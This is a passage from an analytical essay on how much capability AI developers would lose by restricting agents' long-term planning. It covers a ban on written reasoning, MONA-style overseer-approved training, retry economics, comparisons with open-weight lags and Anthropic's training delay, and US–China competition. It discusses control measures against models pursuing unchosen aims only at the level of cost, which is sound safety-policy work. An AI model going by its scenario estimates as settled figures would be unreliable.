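| 3 | 128 | 84 |

The lag never levels off, and after three years the restricted model is seven years from doing what its rivals can already do. Even a customer whose tasks stay the same length waits far longer than in the constant case, though the restricted model can eventually do those tasks.

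A penalty that rises with task length, as in the stronger version of premise 2, produces this pattern if it keeps rising. In the example, the restricted model's horizon grows by only 0.3 doublings each time its rivals' horizon doubles, so *k* grows by about 62 percent. Restriction B, the ban on written reasoning, seemed to work this way up to GPT-5.5, since horizons grew about half as fast without written reasoning as with it. GPT-6 Astra's jump makes that trend less certain.

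Some restrictions might also limit how long a task an agent can ever handle. Under MONA, for example, an agent learns from an overseer's judgement of how each action will turn out. If no overseer can judge consequences more than a month ahead, the agent's horizon might stop growing at about that length, and the restricted model would never catch up.

Small differences in growth rate matter much less. If the restricted model's horizon doubled every 4 months, the gap would widen by only 26 percent a year. After three years, the restricted model would have half its rivals' horizon and be four months behind. It could take years to tell such a restriction from a harmless one, because measured horizons are so uncertain. A fivefold annual widening should show up in a few months if someone tested the restricted and unrestricted versions on the same tasks.

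### Paying for failures with retries

An agent with a low success rate can still be worth using if someone can check its results. Under the half-life model, the restricted agent completes the 8-hour task once in 16 attempts on average, and the unrestricted agent completes it half the time. At $50 an attempt, each success costs an average of $800 with the restricted agent and $100 with the unrestricted one. A company might reasonably pay $800 for a day of skilled work. On METR's curve, the restricted agent needs only 4.3 attempts on average, which cost about $215.

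*Agent economics*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, extends this reasoning to different task lengths. Under the half-life model, the agent's cost per success grows exponentially with the length of the task, while a person's pay grows only in proportion to it. Beyond some length the person is cheaper, and cutting the agent's price increases that length only slightly.

Suppose one attempt costs 1 percent of what a person would charge for the same task. Under the half-life model, the agent is then cheaper than the person on tasks up to 6.6 times as long as its horizon. That limit is 53 hours for an agent with an 8-hour horizon, but only 13 hours for the restricted agent, which has a 2-hour horizon. The restricted agent's price per attempt would have to fall a millionfold for it to reach 53 hours as well.

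This limit largely disappears on METR's curve, because the restricted agent never needs more than 3.3 times as many attempts as the unrestricted one. A 70 percent price cut would therefore make up for the restriction at any task length, and developers could plausibly offer one. The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026) reports that the Chinese model DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28 per task and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 on cybersecurity tasks that both models solved every time.

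All these calculations assume that repeated attempts at a task are independent. In METR's data they are not, since GPT-5 had mixed results on only about a third of the tasks near its horizon. If each attempt at those mixed-result tasks has an even chance of success, then across all tasks near the horizon, a second attempt after a failure succeeds only one time in six, rather than the one in two that independence would imply. Zhao's estimates for typical frontier models imply nearly the same figure, about 15 percent.

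By those estimates, a second attempt at the 8-hour task raises the unrestricted agent's chance of at least one success from 50 to about 58 percent, and the restricted agent's from 23 to about 28 percent. This assumes that Zhao's model holds for both and that *β* is 0.86. Retries therefore help somewhat but don't close much of the gap, because the restricted agent will keep failing many of the tasks it fails at first. Changing the approach between attempts, or telling the agent why the last attempt failed, might help more than running it again unchanged.

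Checking also has to be quick and accurate. If a person needs an hour to review each result, checking 16 attempts takes longer than doing the 8-hour task. Or suppose an automatic check approves every correct result and a tenth of the wrong ones. Then 91 percent of the unrestricted agent's approved results are correct, compared with 40 percent for a restricted agent that succeeds once in 16 attempts, because more of the restricted agent's results are wrong to begin with. At METR's 23 percent success rate, 75 percent of approved results are correct.

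Without a way to check the results, a customer who receives sixteen attempts at a business strategy can't tell which one is good. Voting, which worked for MAKER, fails here because two sound strategies rarely match. Some attempts also can't be repeated. An agent that has sent a supplier a bad offer, for example, can't restart the negotiation. Retries are therefore least useful in the kind of work where a ban on planning would probably hurt performance most.

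### A tax that changes as AI improves

Researchers often call the cost of making AI safe a "safety tax". The term suggests that developers spend a steady share of their resources on safety indefinitely, whereas "solving alignment" suggests a one-time effort. *Safety tax functions* (Cotton-Barratt, 2024) covers both ideas by letting the tax vary with how capable the technology is.

One can plot the tax as a curve, with capability on the horizontal axis and required safety effort on the vertical axis, both on logarithmic scales. For a problem that people solve once, the curve peaks and then falls to nearly nothing. For an ongoing problem, it levels off at some lasting amount of effort. Mixed cases have both a peak and a lasting level. Whether developers can coordinate to make the effort depends on how high the peak is, how suddenly it arrives, how long it lasts and how much effort is still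 needed afterwards. There is no single correct curve, because people who accept more risk will draw a lower one.

On a graph of the horizon penalty against the unrestricted horizon, a constant *k* is a flat line, and the slower-growth example is a straight line that rises forever. Cohen and colleagues' proposal might be a temporary peak, since they would relax their rule once researchers know how to make long-term planners safe. A developer might accept a large penalty for two years if it expects to drop the restriction then, yet refuse a smaller one with no end date.

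The comparison is loose because Cotton-Barratt's tax is a quantity of resources and *k* is a loss of ability. A developer can sometimes make up for lost ability by using more resources. In Jones's experiments with the board game Hex, about 34 times as much training compensated for removing a search of 64 positions. There is no equivalent figure for a language model that is not allowed to search internally.

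### Delays that people already put up with

Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, have trailed the leading closed models for years, and many people use them anyway. AISI measured the gap on hacking tasks. On short tests of specific skills, GLM-5.2, a Chinese model released in June 2026, did about as well as the best models released four months earlier. On simulated networks, where an attack takes many steps, it matched a model released almost seven months earlier. One of these networks would take an expert roughly 20 hours to break through. For most of 2025, open-weight models had been 6 to 10 months behind.

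The gap was larger on longer tasks, which is consistent with the horizon argument. But AISI treats this as weaker evidence, since it comes from fewer tests and doesn't show whether models stall because they lack a particular hacking skill or because they can't keep up a long plan. The gap also may not keep shrinking. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry used Epoch AI's index of cybersecurity benchmarks and put the newer GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind.

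At a doubling time of 3.6 months, a fourfold penalty would put a restricted model about seven months behind, similar to the lag of open-weight models. But open-weight models have advantages that make up for the lag. AISI found them much cheaper than the closed models they matched, and users can modify them and keep their data private. A restricted model's main advantage is a lower risk of pursuing aims its designers didn't choose. That benefits everyone, so an individual customer has little reason to accept a weaker product for it. Open-weight models show that a model can be useful despite a seven-month lag, but not that customers would accept the lag for the sake of safety.

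Anthropic has accepted a delay for that reason. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, announced that the company had put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks to improve its security and alignment. In a passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), he called the delay "very substantial" in a race where leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A commenter on that post pointed out that Anthropic is also moving many researchers from improving capabilities to safety work, so it is giving up more than the six weeks.

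The table shows the horizon penalty that would produce each of these delays. The calculation assumes that the skills in question improve at the same rate as METR's horizons, which is only a rough guide for cybersecurity.

| Existing delay | Months | Equivalent *k* if *D* = 3.6 | Equivalent *k* if *D* = 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's training delay | 1.4 | 1.3 | 1.1 |
| Open-weight models, short cyber tasks | 4 | 2.2 | 1.5 |
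| Open-weight models, simulated networks | just under 7 | 3.8 | 2.0 |
| Open-weight models, most of 2025 | 6 to 10 | 3.2 to 6.9 | 1.8 to 2.7 |

A fourfold penalty would set a company back about five times as far as the six-week delay that Amodei called very substantial, and the setback would last as long as the restriction did. If six weeks is close to the most that a leading company will give up on its own, voluntary restrictions on planning would have to carry a very small penalty.

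### Who else is delayed?

A company cares about how its models compare with its rivals'. *Compute pricing and the AI safety tax*, which summarises a paper written with Robert Trager and Nicholas Emery-Xu, models this formally. Each developer divides its spending between safety, which determines the chance of a disaster, and performance, which determines how well it competes. A developer that spends more on safety becomes less competitive. But if a rule divided every developer's performance by 4, their relative positions wouldn't change, and the pressure to abandon the rule would have to come from customers or from developers it didn't cover.

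Anthropic's positions follow this logic fairly closely. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic says Claude now writes more than 80 percent of its merged code*, the company said earlier in 2026 that it would slow down or pause only if rivals near the frontier verifiably did the same, because a halt by one company would only change who leads. The six-week delay shows that it will accept a small disadvantage alone. It has also started waiting 14 days before using a new frontier model to help build the next one. Amodei proposes a law that would make all frontier companies wait 60 to 90 days, roughly four to six times as long, as Parekh (2026) reports in *Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI*.

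A national law would not stop foreign competitors from using planning. Amodei writes that US companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. If only the US banned planning, a 6-month lead would offset a penalty of about 3.2 at the recent doubling time, and a 12-month lead would offset one of about 10. At the older doubling time, the limits would be 1.8 and 3.3. A constant fourfold penalty would use up most of a 12-month lead at the recent doubling time and exceed it at the older one, but the delay would not grow as task lengths increased.

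Slower growth would eventually erase any lead. If US horizons doubled every 12 months and Chinese horizons every 3.6 months, a 6-month US lead would disappear in about 9 months and a 12-month lead in about 17.

Some safety researchers consider any such lead too short. Lifland (2026), writing for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, argues in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. The US lead over China is much shorter than that, so Lifland thinks an international agreement is probably necessary. Amodei believes that pausing AI development is neither feasible nor desirable. Their disagreement matters for a ban on planning because how much a country loses by adopting the ban depends on how many others adopt it, which is a political question that we can't settle by measuring *k*.

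### If AI speeds up AI research

The lag formula assumes that a restriction doesn't affect how fast a developer makes progress. That assumption is less safe than it used to be. METR found that Anthropic was advancing at about twice its earlier pace, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. It also found no bottleneck or strong diminishing returns that would stop progress from accelerating further, although Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic redacted the supporting analysis. METR guessed that AI accounts for perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration. From this, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI assistance is making Anthropic's progress about 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be.

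The ban's future effect depends on whether it covers the models a company uses internally. If it covers only products, researchers can still work with unrestricted models, so *k* stays at 4 and the lag gets shorter as progress speeds up. Once horizons double every 1.8 months, the restricted product is 3.6 months behind instead of 7.2.

If the ban covers internal models too, the restricted company also does its research more slowly. Assuming each company's speed depends only on what its own AI systems can do, the restricted company passes through the same stages as its unrestricted rival, 7.2 months later. That lag stays constant, but the gap in ability grows. Once the rival's horizon doubles every 1.8 months, 7.2 months is four doublings, so the original fourfold penalty has become sixteenfold.

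Losing AI assistance altogether would slow a company down more. If 1.7 is the right figure and applies to time horizons, a company without AI help would double its time horizon about every 6.1 months instead of every 3.6, and the gap would widen by a factor of 2.6 a year. The company could narrow the gap by copying ideas its rivals publish. But the gap could also widen further, because weaker products might leave the company with less money for computing power.

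A constant lag could also become more serious over time. Lifland and colleagues now expect AI that can replace the best human researchers to arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down substantially. A company seven months behind at that point might still be relying on human researchers while its rival ran an automated laboratory. That prospect is a much stronger reason to drop a restriction than losing a few customers.

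The same slowdown could be part of a government's aim. Amodei's proposed waiting period is meant to limit how quickly AI can improve AI. A ban on internal planning that covered every company's research models might have a similar effect, since no company could use the most effective research agents. No company would then fall behind an unrestricted rival, and the drawback would be that medicines, software and other benefits arrived later.
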